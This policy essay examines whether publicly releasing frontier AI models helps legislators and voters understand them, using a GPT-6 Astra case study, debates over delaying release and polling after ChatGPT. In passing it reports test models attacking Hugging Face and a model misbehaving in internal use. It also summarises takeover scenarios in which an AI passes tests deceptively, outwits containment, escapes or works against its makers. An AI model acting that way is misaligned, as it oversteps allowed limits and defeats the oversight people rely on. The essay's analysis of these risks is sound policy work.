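# Public release as a way for governments and citizens to learn what frontier AI can do

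## Who can see a frontier model, and when

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and most people use them through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind these products spend months inside their companies before anyone outside can use them. A company may also decide never to sell a model.

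The delay matters to legislators, regulators and voters because using AI is a common way to find out what it can do. Other ways include test results published by companies, tests run by governments, disclosures required by some laws, and employees talking to reporters.

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than any they have released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Some of their staff doubt that the strongest of these models are safe to release, and people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

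GPT-6 Astra is a good model for seeing who learns what. OpenAI began to release it on 3 September 2026 and published its own account of the weeks beforehand.

### Training and internal use

A company trains a model on enormous amounts of text, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for success. During training, employees know the model exists, and so does anyone they choose to tell. Outsiders have no reliable way to find out, though they may hear about it by accident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that one of them was a model OpenAI has never publicly named and has since deactivated. The public would probably never have heard of that model without the attack.

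OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack. But according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the attack led it to pause some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems and added monitoring.

Internal use is a company's use of its own model, including for AI research, whether or not outsiders have it. The literature often calls this "internal deployment", sometimes in a narrower sense. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The wider sense is more useful here because a company keeps using a model after it starts selling it. The version employees use may also have different permissions and safeguards from the one customers use. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop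 users from getting harmful help.

*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's own staff got access to Astra in stages. The model first had to pass alignment tests, which roughly check whether it keeps to its instructions and limits. It then went through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it more widely available to staff as a coding agent, a program that carries out programming work by itself. Monitoring software tracked the model's tool use and could call in a person to stop the model.

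At this stage, only the company's staff and the people they invite can test a model. They learn some of what they know through ordinary work. OpenAI has described one case that outsiders would not have known to ask about. A model built to run on its own for very long periods behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways the standard tests had missed. The company cut off access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then let employees use it again.

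Companies use frontier models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In 2025, Stix and colleagues quoted the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, on what companies do with their models during this period: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

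### Limited access and government preview

On 7 August, just under four weeks before Astra's release, the public learned that the model might be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that ties the company's precautions to how dangerous a model's abilities are, defines the term. A model is critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met this standard, the first of its models to do so.

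A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. The executive branch had some direct knowledge of the model, at least in part because the company was willing to contact the government.

Limited access means giving a model to chosen outside partners or officials but not to the public. Some partners get access so that they can use the model. For example, OpenAI reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of "alpha testers", people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Forlini reported that the group included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations in it.

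Other partners run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or completing long tasks. Evaluators often measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. For Astra, the outside evaluators included Irregular, a security company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. OpenAI also lists Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), so a foreign government examined the model in time for the results to appear on release day.

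Two of the hacking tests show that judging a model's capability is harder than it sounds. Irregular set Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and the model solved 86 of them, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous frontier model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts saw something close to one when they gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents and set it to work on a hardened, widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. Irregular tested different targets and ran its tests without access to the public internet, so the two results do not contradict each other. Still, an official who had read only one of them would have come away with a rather different idea of Astra than one who had read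 both.

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing power and the removal of safeguards. SecureBio had unusually good conditions for it, including a version of Astra without the usual refusals on biology. Outside evaluators often get much less. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list limited access to the model, limited information and little time as common complaints, and argue that these make the results less rigorous.

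In a government preview, officials examine a model, or decide who may have it, before its public release. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example than Astra. In late June 2026, OpenAI launched Sol to about 20 partners whom Washington had approved under an executive order on AI, with broad access to come later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Six weeks later, the administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies that officials had briefed that week did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

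CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026, is the US Commerce Department office with the standing job of testing AI models. Its mandate is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it has agreements to evaluate those three companies' models before release.

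### Public release

Public release means making a model available to anyone who signs up or pays, with the company's safeguards switched on. The company usually publishes a system card at the same time, which reports on the model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and began releasing the model in phases the same day, starting with selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

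Some access to Astra remained limited after its release. The ordinary version generally will not write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a given flaw, and in companies the model stays off until an administrator enables it (The Next Web, 2026). Vetted security teams can apply for a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. A senator's aide who signs up for ChatGPT would therefore see much less of Astra's ability to write exploits than a vetted security engineer would.

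OpenAI also revised the system card several times in September, adding a fuller statement of what its alignment tests could not establish and correcting Astra's scores on a set of health questions. The changes were small, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but a ministerial briefing based on the first version would have been slightly out of date within a week.

A publicly released model may still be unavailable in some countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, found that the companies sometimes brought new models to Europe late or not at all. Members of the European Parliament may therefore have to legislate about a model that the American public can already use but they cannot.

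### The internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, measured in months or in capability. The two measures don't always match, since a few weeks' lead might mean a slightly better chatbot or a model that can break into a hardened browser.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI did not plan to release that model for months. A year later, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an unreleased "Model 2" stronger than Claude Mythos 5, its best public model at the time, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026).

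Astra's case suggests that a release narrows the gap only temporarily. On 28 August, six days before the public release began, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. In late September it said it had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had chosen not to release because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

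Companies also have commercial reasons to let the gap grow. Stix and colleagues argue that a model able to do the work of AI researchers gives its owner a growing lead, so the owner has little reason to sell the same advantage to competitors. In 2025, they expected companies to use some systems only internally. The debates that Mills describes are at least consistent with that forecast, although safety is the main reason discussed in those debates.

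All of these examples involve models that a company chose to mention. Outsiders cannot include unannounced models when they estimate the gap, so public estimates are probably too low more often than too high.

### What outsiders can learn, and which outsiders

People tend to use the phrase "knowing what AI can do" for four different things that an outsider might learn about a model.

Outsiders can learn four things about a frontier model. The first is that it exists, which nobody outside the company knew about the unnamed model in the Hugging Face attack. The second is how capable it is, which usually means test results, and these are subject to the elicitation problems in the browser example. The third is how the company uses it. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and reported a score of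 78%. That score is evidence of what Astra could do for OpenAI's research, but it doesn't measure how much of that research Astra now does, and the system card's short section on internal use deals almost entirely with safeguards. The fourth is what the model is like to use, such as how it feels to hand it a week's work or to catch it in a confident mistake. Release conveys this much better than test scores do, at least for the abilities that the safeguards leave switched on.

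The outsiders fall into three audiences. Executive officials are presidents and ministers, their staff, and the agencies under them, including regulators and testing bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI. They are the most likely to get a private briefing or early access, and they can act quickly, but only within their existing legal powers. Legislators can change the law and summon company executives to hearings. They learn much of what they know about a model from the press, voluntary company disclosures and officials, but officials who test a model under a confidentiality agreement may not share much. Voters have no direct say over any particular model, but their beliefs about AI affect which laws politicians think are worth pursuing. They form those beliefs largely from products and news.

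Whether society can stay informed about AI therefore depends on which audience learns which of the four things, by which route, and whether it learns them in time to act. Learning in time is the hardest condition to meet. Voters and legislators who followed the news had 27 days between the first public warning about Astra and the start of its release. In that time, an agency can run tests or press a company to wait, and a legislature can perhaps hold a hearing. Voters can do little except write to their representatives, unless an election falls in that month.

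## The argument that release informs a democracy, and what release costs

The 27 days of warning before Astra's release were too few to pass most laws. Supporters of early release want to give voters and legislators years of warning. If companies release each new model soon after building it, people can learn what AI does by using it and ask for laws before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a disaster.

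According to this argument, releasing a model gives people direct experience of it, which corrects their beliefs about AI. More accurate beliefs lead them to press politicians to act, and politicians then write rules while the stakes are still low. If any of these steps is weak, release does less for democracy than its supporters expect. That wouldn't make release a bad idea, since released models are also useful and profitable.

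### OpenAI's case for gradual release

The best-known statement of the argument is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition, he wrote, is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and downsides themselves, and put regulation in place. He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it very hard to plan without trying things out.

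In addition to release, Altman wanted independent audits before new releases, and he wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size. He also said OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the downsides of release came to outweigh the upsides, for example because released models were empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

OpenAI had once taken nearly the opposite approach. In February 2019, its *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses, and planned a staged release. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why OpenAI changed its mind. In 2019 it had pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare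 was to practice by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It calls this policy iterative deployment and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

This conclusion depends on AI advancing in fairly small steps. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI products that felt like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He also draws a different lesson from GPT-2. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to let anyone download the full model, a step it could not undo, before anyone knew how people would use it. The model turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI could only know that afterwards. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, provided companies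 use it partly to work out when to stop.

OpenAI does sometimes hold back a model. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra within a wider push in the industry to slow development until safety measures catch up. OpenAI had also listed milder options for models that are too risky to release normally, such as limiting them to trusted users or releasing only the technologies they develop. These are sensible precautions, but ordinary people would learn much less from them. Informing society through release therefore stops working at about the point where models become most dangerous and legislators most need to understand them.

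### Where the chain is weak

People can only get experience with a model if it is released, and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 showed that companies no longer decide this alone. The US government had asked for the restriction because of security concerns, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Even after a full release, safeguards hide some of a model's abilities, and most people never look for the rest, so someone who uses it to write emails mainly learns that it writes good emails.

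Experience with AI probably corrects beliefs best when ordinary users can judge the result for themselves, as with a letter or a holiday plan. It is much worse at showing how fast AI is improving, which legislators need to know because laws take a long time to pass. Insiders learn this far earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague at the company saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They stayed at the office trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime, and wondering how to alert people. OpenAI first released a reasoning model in September 2024, more than a year later. Pachocki was reacting to evidence of where the method would lead, whereas people who try a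 finished product mostly learn how far the method has already come.

The link from beliefs to political demands is also loose, because people with the same accurate beliefs can want different things. A translator who discovers that a model can do half of her job might want a law protecting that job, or just a cheaper subscription. The record of public opinion and legislation since ChatGPT's release is a better test of this link than argument is.

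One encouraging case, which suggests that demand may produce rules in time, comes from OpenAI. On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release began, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass mandatory safety requirements for frontier models before it adjourned. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had not endorsed before and reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

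So learning what AI can do can change a powerful organisation's position on a law. But OpenAI did not need a public release to learn what Astra could do, since its staff had been using it for weeks. The bills had also already passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. The stakes were no longer as low as when Altman wrote his essay three years earlier, because OpenAI had since classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity.

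### The safety case against delay

In June 2026 Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, and the US government was restricting GPT-5.6. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that this kind of caution, which many people who worry about AI safety welcome, may be doing harm. Its author tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow down AI development and internal use.

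The argument starts from a simplified story about how AI could take over the world. A company begins using a new AI internally, where it does AI research by itself and builds a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to seize control, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research, and the cycle repeats.

The catastrophe in this story happens after a release, but the author thinks safety checks just before release would come too late. The AI that does the research determines the goals of the AI it builds. If the researcher AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals nobody intended, its successor will probably be misaligned too, and people will have lost their best chance to intervene well before anyone debates releasing the successor. The argument also applies to an AI that faithfully serves a few ambitious people.

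A company could in theory refuse to release any AI strong enough to take over. The post gives four reasons to doubt that this would last. The AI might behave well in tests, so nobody sees a problem. It might outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it. Competition between companies or countries would push them to release something so useful. And the AI might escape, or someone might steal and release it. The first two reasons depend on an AI that is already very good at deceiving and outwitting people, so competition and theft are more persuasive to a reader who doubts that such an AI is close.

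Delaying release also widens the gap between internal and public models, which makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react. Release gives many people access to the best AI, which makes it harder for one group to gain too much power. It also gives outside researchers better models to study and to use in safety work. Limited access for selected researchers, policymakers and businesses would provide some of these benefits, but the author guesses that it would miss most of them. The post offers little support for this guess, even though the case for full release over limited access depends on it.

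The most radical proposal appears in a footnote. Once models can do nearly all the work of AI research, the author would prefer companies to release each one publicly before using it for their own research. Companies now use models internally first. The author concedes that internal use helps a company find out whether a model is aligned, but thinks it would be better to find out in settings where less is at stake than the design of the next model. The post adds that a model too dangerous to use anywhere might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or talk people into deploying it.

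In December 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a rule based on a similar idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) says the wait could be 60 to 90 days at first, and he would add the condition that the public has been able to use the model for at least 90 days. Legislators and voters would then always have had the chance to use the model that is helping to build the next one.

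### The AI 2027 scenario

*Beware delaying public deployment* illustrates the danger of secrecy with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast about an American company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that can triple the speed of the company's research on algorithms. OpenBrain does not release it, partly because it is dangerous and partly to focus on research. Only a small team, the company's leaders, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do.

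OpenBrain briefs the White House and the Pentagon on its model, and officials there care most about its use in cyberwarfare. By May the President has seen an early version of the next model, Agent-3, while most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate how fast AI is moving. Britain's AI testing institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external deployment, so the institute does not see the models OpenBrain keeps internal.

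The public gets its first real look in July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. By then AI has made the company's algorithmic research ten times faster. In October an employee leaks a memo suggesting that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company. By the end of the year, in the darker of the scenario's two endings, company and government leaders are deferring to a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at everything.

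The scenario supports the post's claim that secrecy leaves society too little time, but it gives less support to the idea that release informs people. After Agent-3-mini comes out, enthusiasts celebrate, sceptics list the things it can't do, and everyone agrees that something big is happening but not on what it is. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance and continues to race China. Congress acts only after a leak about a model that the public has never used.

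A defender of release could reply that Agent-3-mini came too late and was too weak to show people the real frontier. Its release also left OpenBrain with a net approval of minus 35%, which may have added to the uproar over the leak. The scenario can't settle this, because its writers chose how the public would react. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still a story about how secrecy could go wrong. The post that cites it was also written by people at the same organisation.

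### Misuse

The most obvious drawback of release is that it also gives criminals and terrorists access. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the effect of delay depends on the timescale. Over the next weeks or months, delaying a dangerous model probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because public use reveals what the risks are and lets many more defenders use the model. Further ahead, the worst dangers may come from technologies that superintelligent AI invents. Specific defences against today's threats would then matter less than how well society had handled AI in general, and the author thinks that delay probably makes society handle it worse.

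In June, the author put the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos quite low, but OpenAI classed Astra as critical in September, so that judgement may not apply to newer models. The balance also differs between kinds of attack. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse to help with dangerous biology without hurting many defenders. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need the same skill at finding flaws.

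Instead of releasing models promptly, companies could always keep public models well behind the frontier, so that defenders with early access have as large a head start as possible. The post concedes that this might be the best way to limit misuse in the near to medium term. But it would cost a lot of money and take discipline, and a society used to weaker models would be badly prepared if the public ones ever jumped forward.

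Patel has a bolder reply to people who think the best models are too dangerous to release. If a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public, he argues, it certainly shouldn't let that model build its successor. He compares this to deciding a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He thinks the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before using the model to build the next one.

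The argument that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous for its developer to use is convincing for misalignment, since an AI that might turn on its users might also sabotage research. It is less convincing for misuse. A perfectly obedient model could still be unsafe to release because some users want to make a virus. A company has few researchers and knows who they are, so when only they use the model, it doesn't have to defend against millions of strangers trying to get past the filters. A company can therefore sometimes have a good reason to withhold a model it still uses.

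Companies deal with misuse mainly by adding safeguards, and Patel accepts that they should take the time to do so. This answers much of the objection but weakens the original argument, because the better the safeguards hide dangerous abilities, the less the public learns about them.

### Faster rivals

Release can also speed up competitors, who can use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest downside of release, since it brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the lead of whichever company is ahead. The author still guesses that the benefits are larger, and points out that companies can block the use of a model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. Patel would allow the same restriction. But this restriction would keep voters from seeing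 how well the model can build better AI, the ability that matters most to both authors' arguments.

Release also accelerates AI development through publicity, which no filter can stop. According to Mowshowitz, ChatGPT's release acted mainly as a starting gun, setting off a huge increase in AI spending and interest and bringing OpenAI itself a great deal of money and attention. Publicity that alerts legislators also alerts investors, who can usually act faster. Mowshowitz adds that releasing models as soon as they are ready sets a precedent for everyone else.

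AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why its author no longer opposes openness. The author used to think openness would intensify the race, but now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that China's government will probably find out about a secret project anyway. The paper compares this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

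The reply is most convincing when applied to rivals with good spies and plenty of money. A smaller company with neither could still gain a lot from a new public model. The reply is stronger on publicity now than it would have been in 2022, because the race that ChatGPT helped start is well under way, and one more release will probably not change how many people have heard of it.

### Getting used to AI

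Altman saw gradual change as an advantage because people could adjust to it. But if each model is only a little better than the last, people may adjust so well that no single release ever alarms them enough to produce a law. Mowshowitz similarly argues that when growth is exponential, people who refuse to respond "too early" and wait for visible effects will inevitably respond too late.

Small, frequent releases don't help unless they persuade people to act on the trend. Suppose legislators act only once AI has visibly caused a certain amount of harm, a law then takes two years to pass, and some dangerous ability doubles every six months. By the time the law takes effect, the ability is sixteen times greater than when it prompted the law.

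Mowshowitz fears that people will remember GPT-2 as a false alarm that made OpenAI look silly, and will take the next warning less seriously.

The main reply, made in *Beware delaying public deployment*, is that if a company holds models back and the public ones later leap ahead, society may be less ready than if it had watched steady improvement. This is plausible for updating software or retraining workers. It is less clear for legislation, because people in 2026 seem to have changed their minds about policy mostly when progress sped up. OpenAI reconsidered the California bills after a jump in capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) decided that companies must slow down partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

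Both cases involve company insiders, so they are weak evidence of how voters react to a jump in capability. But they suggest that the smooth progress that makes adaptation easy may also make it hard to pass laws.

### Dependence

People and businesses come to rely on released models, which gives them, like investors, reason to oppose rules that might take those models away. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who objected to the government's delay of GPT-5.6 on commercial grounds. Ball argued that companies recover a large part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. He added that the boom in AI data centres assumes customers all over the world, and that nobody is spending $100 billion on one to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

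Ball meant this as an argument against delay. It also describes well how release creates opposition to strict rules, because restricting sales will be painful in an economy where people have invested on the assumption that sales will be wide.

Patel expects pressure against release instead. If each new model visibly threatens the jobs of another group of workers, companies may fear that releases will anger the public and the government, and may prefer to continue their research in private. He also notes that, as far as the data show, AI has not yet fully automated any white-collar job. Dependence on AI and resentment of it can grow together. In *AI 2027*, a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend in the same month that OpenBrain is deeply unpopular.

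Which of the two matters more may depend on the rule. A ban on a popular product would upset its users, but a rule about testing, security, or what a company does with unreleased models takes nothing away from them. The federal requirements that Lehane supports, such as independent assessment and incident reporting, are mostly of the second kind, which is perhaps one reason a company with so many customers can support them. Dependence is therefore a stronger objection for people who think governments will have to take models off the market than for people who mainly want inspections.

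### Consent

Some critics object to iterative deployment because nobody asked the public to take part. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2023) imagines a drug company that knows its drug has safety problems and announces that gradual release is the best way to deal with them. Nobody would accept this, he writes, because a drug company has to show that a product is safe and effective before selling it widely. He wants AI companies to test their products first on informed volunteers under controlled conditions. He also argues that releasing a flawed product repeatedly does not by itself fix it.

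Mizrahi is right on the last point, that release only produces information and somebody then has to act on it. OpenAI's later statement partly addresses this by describing assessments before and after deployment, along with continuous monitoring, but the company still decides for itself when a model is ready.

The comparison with drugs is less helpful in other respects. A drug mostly affects the person who takes it, so that person's consent counts for a lot. If somebody uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients have not consented to the risk, and a trial with willing volunteers would not have sought their consent either. Regulators would also learn much more from trials than voters would, so trials could replace only part of what release is supposed to do. Even for drugs, Mizrahi notes, researchers keep studying the effects in a larger population after approval, which is a modest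 version of learning from release.

The consent objection also applies to models that companies don't release. If AI Futures Project is right, a few dozen people could end up secretly making decisions that affect everyone. The public would have consented to that even less than it consented to ChatGPT, since people who refuse to use a public model at least know it exists.

### Delay without a slowdown

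All of these drawbacks depend on what a company does with a model while the public waits. If it keeps using the model for research, the public falls further behind the frontier every week, and the AI Futures argument applies in full. If it instead stops internal use and development, the public loses some early experience but does not fall behind.

AI companies have mostly continued their internal work in 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February. Four months later, Anthropic had not released it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, but the pause ended before Astra came out. The closest thing to an exception was the US government's use of export controls to delay another Anthropic model, Claude Fable. This may have delayed internal use too, though not development.

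Rules that apply only at release don't cover what companies do with their models before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) says that testing before release makes sense for products whose risks come from customers, but that outsiders can steal a powerful AI model, and employees can misuse it, even if nobody sells it. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), Ball expects companies to make more and more of their most consequential decisions before any release. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that laws like the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 could widen the gap between companies' internal models and public ones, because they add duties that a company must meet before release. The author is far from confident that these laws do net harm.

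Companies may also find release less attractive over time. Patel points out that preparing a model for customers takes a lot of dull work, such as building filters, dealing with lawyers and cloud partners, and training the model to make slides, none of which helps the company build a better AI researcher. If research speeds up, a gap of the same number of months between internal and public models will mean a larger difference in ability. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more sceptical and expects steady acceleration and plenty of competition instead of a sudden leap by one isolated group.

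Some people hope that delaying release will lead to a wider slowdown. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this could happen and asks those who are counting on it to admit it, at least to themselves. One small sign of a slowdown is Anthropic's promise, as a first step, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. During such a pause, a delayed release would do much less harm.

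Outsiders can't easily tell which of these situations they are in. When a company announces that it is holding a model back for safety, voters don't know whether its researchers have stopped using the model or are using it to develop the next one. They can't find out by trying the company's latest public model either.

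## How opinion and law moved after ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the best test case for the argument that public release informs a democracy. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who signed up, and within months politicians on several continents were talking about it. If experience of AI corrects people's beliefs, and those beliefs lead to laws, both effects should have followed this release.

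Attention to AI rose sharply within a year of ChatGPT's release. Some rules followed, mostly where a bill or a regulator already existed. The US Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models, although most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

### Use and worry

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Pew changed its question in 2026, so the last rise is less certain than the others. In 2026, 61% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. The median US senator was about 65 when the current Congress began. If senators resemble other Americans of their age, most know ChatGPT mainly through other people, including their much younger staff.

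The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023, according to Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (Tyson and Kikuchi, 2023). Later Pew surveys found 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

This timing fits poorly with the idea that people change their views by using AI. Worry jumped by 14 points while fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT, then stayed flat while the share of users almost doubled. Older people, who used it least, were also the most worried. Most people probably formed their opinion from the news, or from what a colleague or grandchild told them, rather than by testing AI themselves. Release still matters on this account, since it gave journalists and users something to describe.

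People who worry about AI don't necessarily expect the government to help. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 40% thought AI would make society worse, 67% did not trust the government to regulate it, and 59% distrusted AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

### Does using AI change minds?

Few studies can show whether using AI changes people's opinions of it, and the best experiment was designed to measure productivity. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their jobs and had a randomly chosen half sign up for ChatGPT between the tasks. That half then worked faster and wrote better. Afterward, they were also both more concerned and more excited about automation than the people who had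 not used ChatGPT.

Because Noy and Zhang assigned ChatGPT at random, the change in attitude is very likely due to ChatGPT. But the participants used it only briefly, and the questions were about automation, not regulation or catastrophic risk. The result suggests that trying AI makes people both more concerned and more excited, which would barely change the results of a poll that asks whether concern outweighs excitement.

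Surveys taken before ChatGPT give more support to the view that familiarity reassures people. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of American adults from 2018 and 2020. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more willing to accept self-driving cars, automated surgery and automated cyber defence, though not autonomous weapons. They were less keen on AI that took over tasks they already knew how to do. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because people who like technology tend to seek it out.

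Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found something close to the opposite in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. People who scored worse on tests of how AI works were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Both findings could be true, since a person might use a chatbot every day and like it more and more without understanding it any better.

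None of these studies measured whether using AI makes someone want it regulated. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by paying for a random group of voters to use a frontier model for six months, then asking both them and a group without access which laws they support. Until someone runs one, the claim that using AI leads people to demand regulation rests mostly on timing and anecdotes.

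### Politicians who tried it

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to look into AI. He also published a New York Times essay, "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out", calling for a federal agency to regulate AI.

On 16 May 2023 a Senate judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. Altman asked the senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to plead for regulation.

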